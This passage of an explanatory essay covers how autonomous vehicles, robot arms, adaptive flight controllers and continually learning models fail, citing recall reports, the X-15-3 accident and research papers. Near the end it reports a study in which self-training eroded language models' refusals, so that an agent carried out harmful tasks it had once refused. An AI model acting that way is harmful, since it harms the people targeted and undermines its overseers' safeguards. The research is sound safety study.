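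By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact when its software first labelled her a bicycle. It needed about 42 m to stop within the software's normal braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment would probably have come just early enough for the car to stop.

Two more rules made the outcome worse. The software waited one second after recognising an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down and streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.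 In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Most of this was a flaw in the design rather than a gap in the training data. If the model had seen too few people on dark roads, more examples might have helped it label this woman correctly sooner. But engineers had written the rule that discarded her earlier positions, and it would still have applied to the next object whose label kept changing. Learning on the job would not have removed the rule either if it adjusted only the weights that produced the labels. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. After the crash, the company changed the rules so that the software kept an object's history when its label changed and braked as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only soften a collision.

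### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis have no operator on board to take over. In autumn 2025 some of them drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, when children might be crossing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and it sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the road.

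The cars had therefore recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly. An update introduced the fault by changing how two parts of the software worked together, and the company's release tests did not catch it. Periodic updates carry this risk, which a system left unchanged would have avoided.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Media reports had meanwhile prompted the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

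The correction did not end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* says the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But a year later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

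At least one later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Designers usually want a system to request help when it is uncertain, but this works only if the helper answers correctly.

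### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before going.

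The waiting did little harm until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help, though Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of them. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself.

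According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times and that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The 1,500 figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

A test of one car at one dark junction would not have exposed this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the last will wait nearly 14 minutes. The 3/n rule for clean trials assumes one trial doesn't affect the next, but during the power cut each car that asked for help lengthened the wait for the others.

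Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often.

### Floods and closed lanes in 2026

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross but again responded badly, slowing the car and driving on. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, much as an aviation regulator would limit a system to its approved conditions. About two weeks after the recall, SFist (2026) reported that the company had suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

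Waymo's cars had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (Waymo, 2026) lists one car that drove past closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April and five that did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company stopped freeway trips, corrected the software and resumed the trips on 25 June.

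The correction did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, effective 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then halted freeway trips nationwide and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

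| Failure | Known events | Vehicles recalled | What happened after the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus, September to November 2025 | 12 citations | 3,067 | More violations and a new federal inquiry |
| Driving into a flooded road, April 2026 | 1 in the recall report | 3,791 | Service suspended in four cities in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | 13 cars | 3,871 | 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and November |
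| Entering closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | 11 | 4,488 | Freeway trips stopped, remedy in development |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the school-bus fault or the autumn closed-lane incidents. A separate recall in November followed a collision. The car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, and then something briefly hid the officer from view.

### A good average with unusual failures

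These counts are small relative to the distance the cars have driven. In December 2025 Waymo reported a total of more than 100 million driverless miles, and during 2026 it reported a total of more than 200 million. If the cars drove very roughly 100 million miles in the period when the table's 24 freeway incidents occurred, there was about one incident every four million miles.

That rate is hard to interpret, since most of those miles were not near a closed freeway lane. It would be more useful to know what share of the closed lanes that cars came to they then entered. The failures were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 cars in the spring recall going wrong on two days. This is to be expected when every car runs the same software and meets the same roadworks.

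Rivers reports Waymo's latest claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) cites the company's chief safety officer as saying that its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is 12 times lower than that of human drivers.

The company produced these comparisons itself, but even if they are right, they don't conflict with the recalls. Crash rates depend mostly on everyday situations, such as a car braking ahead, and an attentive machine can be much better than people at handling those. The same machine may still drive through cones that almost any person would recognise. The lack of collisions also doesn't prove that entering a construction zone is safe. After 24 entries without one, the collision risk could still be as high as about 12% per entry, even if the entries were independent.

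### Robot arms on altered tasks

Researchers can test robots more systematically, because they can change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The models they test take camera images and a written instruction and produce the arm's movements.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) altered the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in a set of standard robot tasks. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks could fall to 0% on the altered ones. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the target was replaced with an unrelated object, so they had apparently memorised movements instead of learning to find the target.

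*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven features, including lighting, camera angle and the arm's starting position. Modest changes to the camera angle or starting position could reduce success from 95% to below 30%, while changes in lighting generally did less harm. Rewording the instructions also made little difference, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. Asking for a different object in the same scene is therefore a better way to test whether a robot follows instructions than rewording them.

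The standard LIBERO tasks closely resemble the training demonstrations, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a robot would work in a real kitchen. Developers have released many newer robot models since 2025, and these percentages don't cover them. The test results are still a good reason for a buyer to ask for scores on altered tasks as well as standard ones.

### Whether enough variety would solve the problem

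Some supporters of fixed systems expect these failures to disappear as training becomes broader. Variety helped when researchers moved CoinRun's coin during training and when the block-pushing robot trained on more shapes.

Simulation can supply variety that would be expensive or dangerous to collect in the real world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a system entirely in simulation, while a program kept widening the range of conditions, such as friction and the size of the cube. The system then controlled a real robot hand and solved the hardest scrambles about 20% of the time and easier ones about 60%. It could often keep working when researchers tied two of the hand's fingers together or put a rubber glove on the hand.

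The hand's network kept a short-term memory of what had just happened, so it could adjust to the real cube while its weights stayed the same. Large language models do something similar when they follow a new instruction or copy a pattern from a few examples in their input. A system trained on enough different conditions may therefore cope with one that was not in its training. For example, a delivery robot trained on many levels of friction might adjust to a floor with unfamiliar grip.

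Broader training is difficult because designers have to choose what to vary. A simulator that varies friction and lighting won't include school buses unless someone adds them. Rare events also make it hard to tell whether training is varied enough.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event on the roads, and each occurs on average once in 10 million miles. A fleet would encounter one of these events every 10,000 miles on average, but a single car driving 50,000 miles a year would encounter any given kind only about once in 200 years.

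If the events are independent, the chance that a fleet has not met a given kind of event after m miles is e^(−m/10,000,000). After 10 million miles this chance is 36.8%, so about 368 of the 1,000 kinds are still new to the fleet. After 100 million miles, the fleet has almost certainly met nearly all of them. If engineers could always correct a problem after one encounter, more driving would eventually eliminate such problems.

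If there are also 100,000 rarer kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, together they account for one event every 100,000 miles. That is a tenth as many as the first group, so nobody would notice them much at first.

| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds still new, out of the first 1,000 | Average miles between new kinds from this group | Kinds still new, out of the rarer 100,000 | Average miles between new kinds from this group |
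|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 368 | 27,000 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| 30 million | 50 | 201,000 | 99,700 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 0 | 220 million | 99,005 | 101,000 |

The first 100 million miles reduce the rate of new kinds by about 91%, but the next 100 million hardly reduce it further, lengthening the average gap from 101,000 miles to only 102,000. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would be far too optimistic about how quickly the rate would approach zero.

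Nobody knows how many kinds of rare event there are or how often each occurs. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that doesn't need this information to estimate how often new kinds will appear. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total distance driven. After 100 million miles, the fleet in the example would have seen about 990 of the rarer kinds exactly once. That gives a rate of one new kind every 101,000 miles, which matches the table.

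The method can therefore show a company that many surprises remain, but not what they are or how dangerous they might be. It also relies on conditions staying the same. The school-bus fault came with a software release, so miles driven earlier could not have revealed it. Engineers also have to decide what counts as a new kind of event. Waymo's cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but a whole district of them caused a new problem.

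Broader training helps most by making a system more likely to handle kinds of event it has never met. If a system meets a new kind every 101,000 miles and copes with 99% of them, it fails at one only about once in ten million miles. If it copes with 99.9%, it fails about once in a hundred million. Such improvements could make a fixed system safer than human drivers long before it had met every kind of event, and Waymo's crash figures suggest that this can happen.

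Broader training would still not make the remaining failures harmless or evenly spread. Thirteen Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 even though roadworks are common, and 11 more incidents followed in the autumn, after the company had corrected its software. If seven cars make the same mistake in one day, the most useful improvement might be a faster way to warn the other six after the first goes wrong. Someone would have to recognise the first entry as a mistake, but the cars could keep the same weights.

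## How controllers that adjust themselves become unstable

The Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes kept the same software all day, so they could repeat a mistake but not learn a worse one. A machine that changes itself as it works can make its own behavior worse. Engineers have dealt with this problem longest in adaptive control, in which a controller changes its own settings in response to the errors it observes.

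A controller turns measurements into commands. An autopilot, for example, compares an aircraft's pitch with the pitch the pilot wants and moves the tail to reduce the difference. The controller's gain determines how strongly it reacts to an error of a given size. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, but overcorrects and begins to oscillate if it is too high.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when new aircraft flew in such varied conditions that controllers with fixed settings no longer suited them. The MIT rule, published in 1958, moved each setting in the direction that reduced the error, much as online gradient descent does. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a machine unstable, especially if there was a long delay between measuring the error and adjusting the setting.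 In the 1960s, researchers therefore began to design adjustment rules together with a proof that the machine would settle. Regret bounds can't provide this proof, because they don't show whether the machine's motion dies down.

### A proof that the error dies away

Let x be the error, such as the number of degrees by which an aircraft's nose is off target. Left alone, the error grows at a rate a times its size, where a is a positive number that the designer doesn't know. The controller applies a correction u, proportional to the error:

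dx/dt = ax + u, with u = −kx

Together these give dx/dt = (a − k)x, so the error shrinks whenever the gain k is larger than a. Since the designer can't tell how large k has to be, the controller raises it for as long as there is an error:

dk/dt = gx²

Here g sets the speed of learning. To prove that this works, choose any number K larger than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − K)²/2g

V is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles energy in that it is never negative and, if the design is sound, never increases. Its rate of change is

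dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − K)x² = −(K − a)x²

The unknown gain k cancels out, and the result is never positive, so V can't rise and neither x nor k can grow without limit. V also can't fall below zero, so the total of x² over all time must be finite. Since x can't jump, it must approach zero.

In this simple case, gx² + (k − a)² also stays constant, so the final gain can be calculated exactly. Suppose a = 1 and g = 10, and the controller starts with an error of 1 and no gain. The error rises to 1.05, then decays to zero as the gain settles at about 4.3, although any gain above 1 would have been enough to steady the machine. The controller succeeds without determining the value of a, and a larger initial error would have led to a higher final gain.

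### What noise and delay do to the proof

The proof assumes a perfect sensor and a correction that takes effect at once. Real machines move their control surfaces with actuators, such as hydraulic rams, which take time to respond. Suppose the command passes through two actuator stages that each lag by 0.1 seconds. With a = 1 and a constant gain, the machine's motion is then a combination of terms of the form eˢᵗ, where s satisfies

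(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0

or, multiplied out,

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check for such equations, shows that the motion dies away only if k > 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(k − 1), so the gain k must stay between 1 and 16.2. At the upper limit, the machine swings back and forth about 1.4 times a second, and each correction arrives so late that it keeps the next swing going.

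If the sensor is noisy, the controller receives a measurement y that includes the noise instead of the true x, so its rule becomes dk/dt = gy². A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. If the mean square of y stays at 0.01, which means y is typically about 0.1 away from zero, the gain rises by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a second. Starting from 2, it reaches 16.2 after about 142 seconds.

During most of that time the machine would seem to work well. In practice the gain would rise faster towards the end, because a loop close to instability amplifies noise. Once the gain passes the limit, the oscillation grows, and the larger error makes the rule raise the gain even faster.

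Control engineers call behaviour that a design leaves out, such as these lags, unmodelled dynamics. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) examined a wide class of adaptive algorithms with such dynamics and with disturbances in the measured output. Their fuller account, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), identifies two parts of the adaptive loop in which a limited input can produce an unlimited output. The rule dk/dt = gy² has the same weakness, because small noise that never stops will push the gain up for ever. Commands that oscillate at certain frequencies could also make the adaptive algorithms in these papers unstable.

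In a thesis on the same work, Rohrs (1982) concluded that engineers could not use any of these algorithms with confidence, because "instability will set in with a high probability". Many of the algorithms came with stability proofs, which were correct but applied to machines without the lags and disturbances that real machines have.

### What the repairs guarantee and cost

The simplest repair is to limit the settings. In the example, if the designer caps the gain at 9, it can rise no higher and the machine will remain stable. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that suitable limits keep the motion bounded, whatever the starting point or command. Their proof covers machines with a single measured quantity and a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the 1982 counterexample. But bounded motion can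 still be inaccurate, and the designer has to know in advance which limits are safe.

In the example, the safe range depends on a, the number that the designer doesn't know:

| Value of a | Gain must be above | Gain must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | No constant gain works | No constant gain works |

If a can be anything from 1 to 4, the upper limit on the gain has to be below 7.2. But then a fixed gain of 6 would stabilize all of these machines without any learning. Adaptation is necessary for stability only when conditions vary so much that no single gain is safe in all of them, and then no single upper limit is both safe and high enough.

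A dead zone stops adaptation while the measured error is small. If the controller ignores readings between −0.2 and 0.2 when it adjusts the gain, noise that stays inside that band can't change the gain, but the controller also doesn't adapt to real errors of that size. The designer also has to know how large the noise can get. If the noise in the example follows a bell curve, about 5% of readings fall outside the band, and the gain still reaches 16.2 after about nine minutes. A dead zone doesn't protect against a single large jolt either. A jolt that pushed the error to 5 would raise the gain from 2 to about 16.8, even without noise.

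With leakage, the gain drifts back towards a chosen value when nothing pushes it up. If the controller subtracts 0.02(k − 2) from the rate of change, the same noise raises the gain only to 7, where the push and the leak balance. Leakage also lets the gain recover after a jolt, which neither a limit nor a dead zone does. But leakage alone doesn't guarantee a safe gain, since noise twice as large would move the balance point to 22. It can also make the controller lose what it has learned. If the gain leaked towards zero instead of 2, a gain of 4.3 would fall below 1 after about 73 seconds of calm, and the error would start to grow again.

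Annaswamy and Fradkov describe another approach, which is to keep the machine moving in varied ways so that its measurements contain enough information to determine the right settings. This works if the movement is large enough compared with the disturbances, but it is a clear drawback on an aircraft with passengers. Without such movement, the settings can drift during a quiet period until a disturbance sets off a short burst of large errors, after which the machine settles again.

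More elaborate controllers still have these limits. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of machines, but only if the unmodelled part of their behaviour stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may leave less of the machine's behaviour unmodelled, but it can also lower the threshold because its outputs may change more sharply with its inputs. A more accurate model therefore does not necessarily make a controller safer.

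### An aircraft that looked for the edge of instability

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used for research from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air and moving the tail had very little effect. As the aircraft fell back into thicker air, the tail became effective again within a minute or two, and a controller gain that had been harmless near the top of the climb could make the aircraft unstable.

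On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive system, Honeywell's MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the controls began a small oscillation on the verge of instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Unlike the rule in the worked example, it could lower the gain as well as raise it, but it was designed to operate close to instability.

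The MH-96 worked well on most of its 65 flights. Two lasting faults affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Pilots liked it best outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. In those phases it damped the aircraft's motions earlier than the fixed-gain system did, which left them free to check other instruments. They found little difference during the rocket-powered climb and after re-entry. The MH-96 also coped with changes to the aircraft, such as pods on the wing tips, and its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data.

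The MH-96 often set the gain wrong, though usually without consequence. Electrical noise, turbulence or a busy pilot could produce signals that resembled the start of an oscillation, and the MH-96 would then reduce gain that the aircraft needed. Large commands could saturate the electronics, which hid the real oscillation and let the gain rise too far.

The tail controlled both pitch and roll, and its actuators could move no faster than 26 degrees a second. When pitch commands used all of that speed, the tail could not also respond to roll commands. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. One cause was that the pitch gain was at its upper limit, far above the safe value for the conditions. The MH-96's limit had to be high enough for flight in thin air, so it did not prevent the gain from being too high in thick air.

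### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on its 65th flight, carrying several experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the following sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Minutes and seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | A motor in a wing-tip experiment begins to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes |
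| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks further than planned, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 2:21 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes its highest point, at about 261,000 feet |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
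| 3:32 | He reports that the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Adams was killed. The final oscillation was a limit cycle, a swing that keeps itself going at a roughly constant size. The actuators' speed limit set that size. The control surfaces fell behind their commands, and the delay fed the next swing, as the actuator lags do in the worked example. According to NASA's 1971 account, saturation in one direction of control also removed control in another, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they exceeded the airframe's strength.

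### How far adaptation was to blame

Popular accounts often blame the adaptive system for the crash. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), for example, says that the system started the aircraft oscillating during the dive and that the growing motion then broke it up. Barshi and colleagues agree about those last 17 seconds, attributing the destruction to loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 induced and noting the system's known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain.

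Barshi and colleagues, however, trace the start of the accident to the arcing motor. Managers had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment that they did not consider critical to flight. Ground control saw signs of trouble but kept reassuring Adams, telling him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

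The cockpit display also contributed. Its main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams seems to have mistaken one for the other, so he did not correct the drift in heading. The original investigation also suspected vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

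Adaptation probably also did some harm before the spin. The MH-96 switched on the steering rockets according to its gain, so electrical noise that lowered the gain could interrupt them. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance. They also believe he forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control of the rockets, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

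The adaptive system was therefore a direct cause of the break-up but not of the emergency. Nobody knows whether a fixed-gain X-15 would have survived the same electrical fault and spin. The strongest criticism of the MH-96 is the narrower one that a fault in one experiment could corrupt the signals it learned from, and that it then worked against the pilot.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested whether a more modern adaptive controller would have done better than the MH-96. They first simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path and spun. It completed the flight when they replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller that had limits on its settings, was built on a well-designed fixed controller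 and accounted for how far the control surfaces could move.

This is good evidence that the later methods can handle a large loss of control, but weaker evidence about the accident, because Dydek and colleagues chose the 80% loss and reconstructed the events without flight recordings. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams recovered from his. They say all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with the new controller, but their simulation did not include a misread instrument or ground control's decisions.

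### A rocket with a limited adaptive system

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of X-15-3 as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA nevertheless returned to adaptive control for the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions. One reason was that controllers without adaptation had failed too. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) mentions a Conestoga rocket lost in 1995 because its designers had misjudged how it would bend. Its control system began a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation, that used up the hydraulic fluid. An adaptive system might have prevented this.

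The Space Launch System has a conventional controller whose gains follow a schedule prepared before launch. The adaptive part multiplies this controller's commands by a number m, which changes roughly according to

dm/dt = c × (tracking error − rapid oscillation − (m − 1))

The constant c sets how fast m changes. The tracking term measures how far the rocket's response differs from the intended one and raises m when the rocket is sluggish. The oscillation term lowers m when the engines' steering commands contain fast vibrations. The designers took this idea partly from the X-15. The last term, leakage, returns m to 1 when neither of the other two is active. The early design kept m between 0.5 and 2.

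Engineers could therefore check that the rocket was stable with m held at either limit, but this did not prove it would be stable while m was changing. They could prove stability for a modified design with only the tracking and leakage terms. No known proof covered the oscillation term, so they used approximate methods and simulations designed to make the system fail. In the simulations, adaptation let the rocket tolerate, on average, about 1.8 times as much extra gain before it became unstable. The designers also decided against raising m to the point where a limit cycle began, whereas the MH-96 had deliberately raised its gain that far.

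In 2013 NASA tested the system on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's slower response and flew 95 rocket-like trajectories. Some tests included failures, and in others the system suppressed a vibration that the engineers had deliberately made unstable. The system first launched on Artemis I, on 16 November 2022. The multipliers stayed within 10% of 1 for most of the climb, with a larger change in yaw as the boosters burned out. The launch is good evidence that the adaptive system does no harm on a normal flight. Because the system had little to correct, the evidence that it would help in an emergency still comes from the jet tests and simulations.

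## How learning on the job goes wrong without an attacker

The Space Launch System's adaptive controller changes only a few multipliers within fixed limits, whereas a neural network that learns on the job may change billions of weights. Even with honest users and working sensors, the network can lose old abilities as it gains new ones, do damage while it tries things out, or learn from data that its own behaviour has distorted.

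### New learning that overwrites old

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when new learning overwrites the weights that held it. A model with two weights can show how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 1. Both weights start at 0. Because the two inputs are equal, training raises the weights equally until each is 0.5 and the output is 1.

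Task B comes next, with input (1, 0) and right answer 0. The model outputs 0.5. Since the second input is 0, w₂ doesn't affect the output, so training changes only w₁ and the weights move to (0, 0.5). The model now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen to 0.5. The model could get both tasks right with weights (0, 1), but training on B alone can't reach them because it leaves w₂ at 0.5.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose the model alternates between the two tasks and corrects its whole error each time, splitting the correction equally among the weights that affect the output.

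| Latest training | Weights | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B again | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each further round halves the remaining error on A, so the weights approach (0, 1). But replay requires the old data, which a company adapting another company's model often doesn't have. Replay also protects only the abilities for which somebody kept examples.

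Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Both weights mattered equally for task A, so both get the same penalty. If the penalty for moving a weight away from 0.5 counts as much as the error on B, training on B stops at (0.25, 0.5). The model then outputs 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, which is partly wrong on both. Penalising changes to the sum w₁ + w₂ instead would have led to (0, 1), because A depends only on the sum. But this requires knowing how the weights work together, and a model with 27 billion weights has more than 10²⁰ pairs of them.

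A related method penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites work by Kaczér and colleagues in which this penalty reduced misaligned behaviour after further training but also made the model worse at its task.

A sparse update changes only a small share of the weights, which helps protect old abilities if they depend little on those weights. It wouldn't help in the two-weight model, because training on B changed only one weight and A depended on it. AdaJEPA's updates to its last layers were sparse, but they were too short-lived to show how well sparse updates protect old abilities over months.

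### Self-training that weakened refusals

A model may lose an ability that nobody is measuring. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave models harmful requests before and after self-training, in which a model makes up its own practice tasks and learns from attempting them. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and solves them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely in two general tests, and the percentage of requests for malicious code that it refused.

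| Starting model | HarmBench, before and after | SALAD-Bench, before and after | Malicious code refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

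The first model's fall on HarmBench amounts to only 18 of 400 requests and could be partly chance. Every model also did worse on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. The sharpest change was in requests for malicious code, where the smaller Coder model went from refusing about 50 of 160 to refusing one. When Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

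The decline occurred even when the practice tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful data would not have prevented it. Forgetting may explain it, since practice at coding could have changed weights that also supported refusal, much as task B changed w₁. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and easy to erode. The models may also have learned to attempt whatever they were asked, because Absolute-Zero rewards solutions and never refusals. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

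In a second method of self-training, SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, practised on tasks that became harder as it improved. After this training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky tasks, up from 39.5%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for tasks involving phishing websites but fell for those involving CAPTCHA checks, though there were only about 14 tasks of each type. The agent also carried out harmful instructions that it had refused before the training. For example, when asked to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, it opened an image editor and began the task.

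Shao and colleagues then gave the smallest Absolute-Zero model a short course of safety training, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering most of the loss from the original 64.0%. A system that learned continuously would need such repairs repeatedly, and somebody would have to notice which ability needed repairing. None of these models was serving customers while it trained, so the results are evidence of what self-training does to weights, but not of how quickly a product would deteriorate in use.

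### The cost of trying everything

To improve on what it already does, a learner has to find out what other actions lead to. Suppose a robot has 20 actions that it has never tried, and each carries an independent 1% chance of irreversible harm. If it tries all 20, the chance of irreversible harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 such actions, the chance is about 63%.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a learner must never stop exploring if it is to have a certain guarantee of eventually performing as well as possible. A cautious designer who had the robot stop when the remaining actions no longer seemed worth the risk would lose that guarantee.

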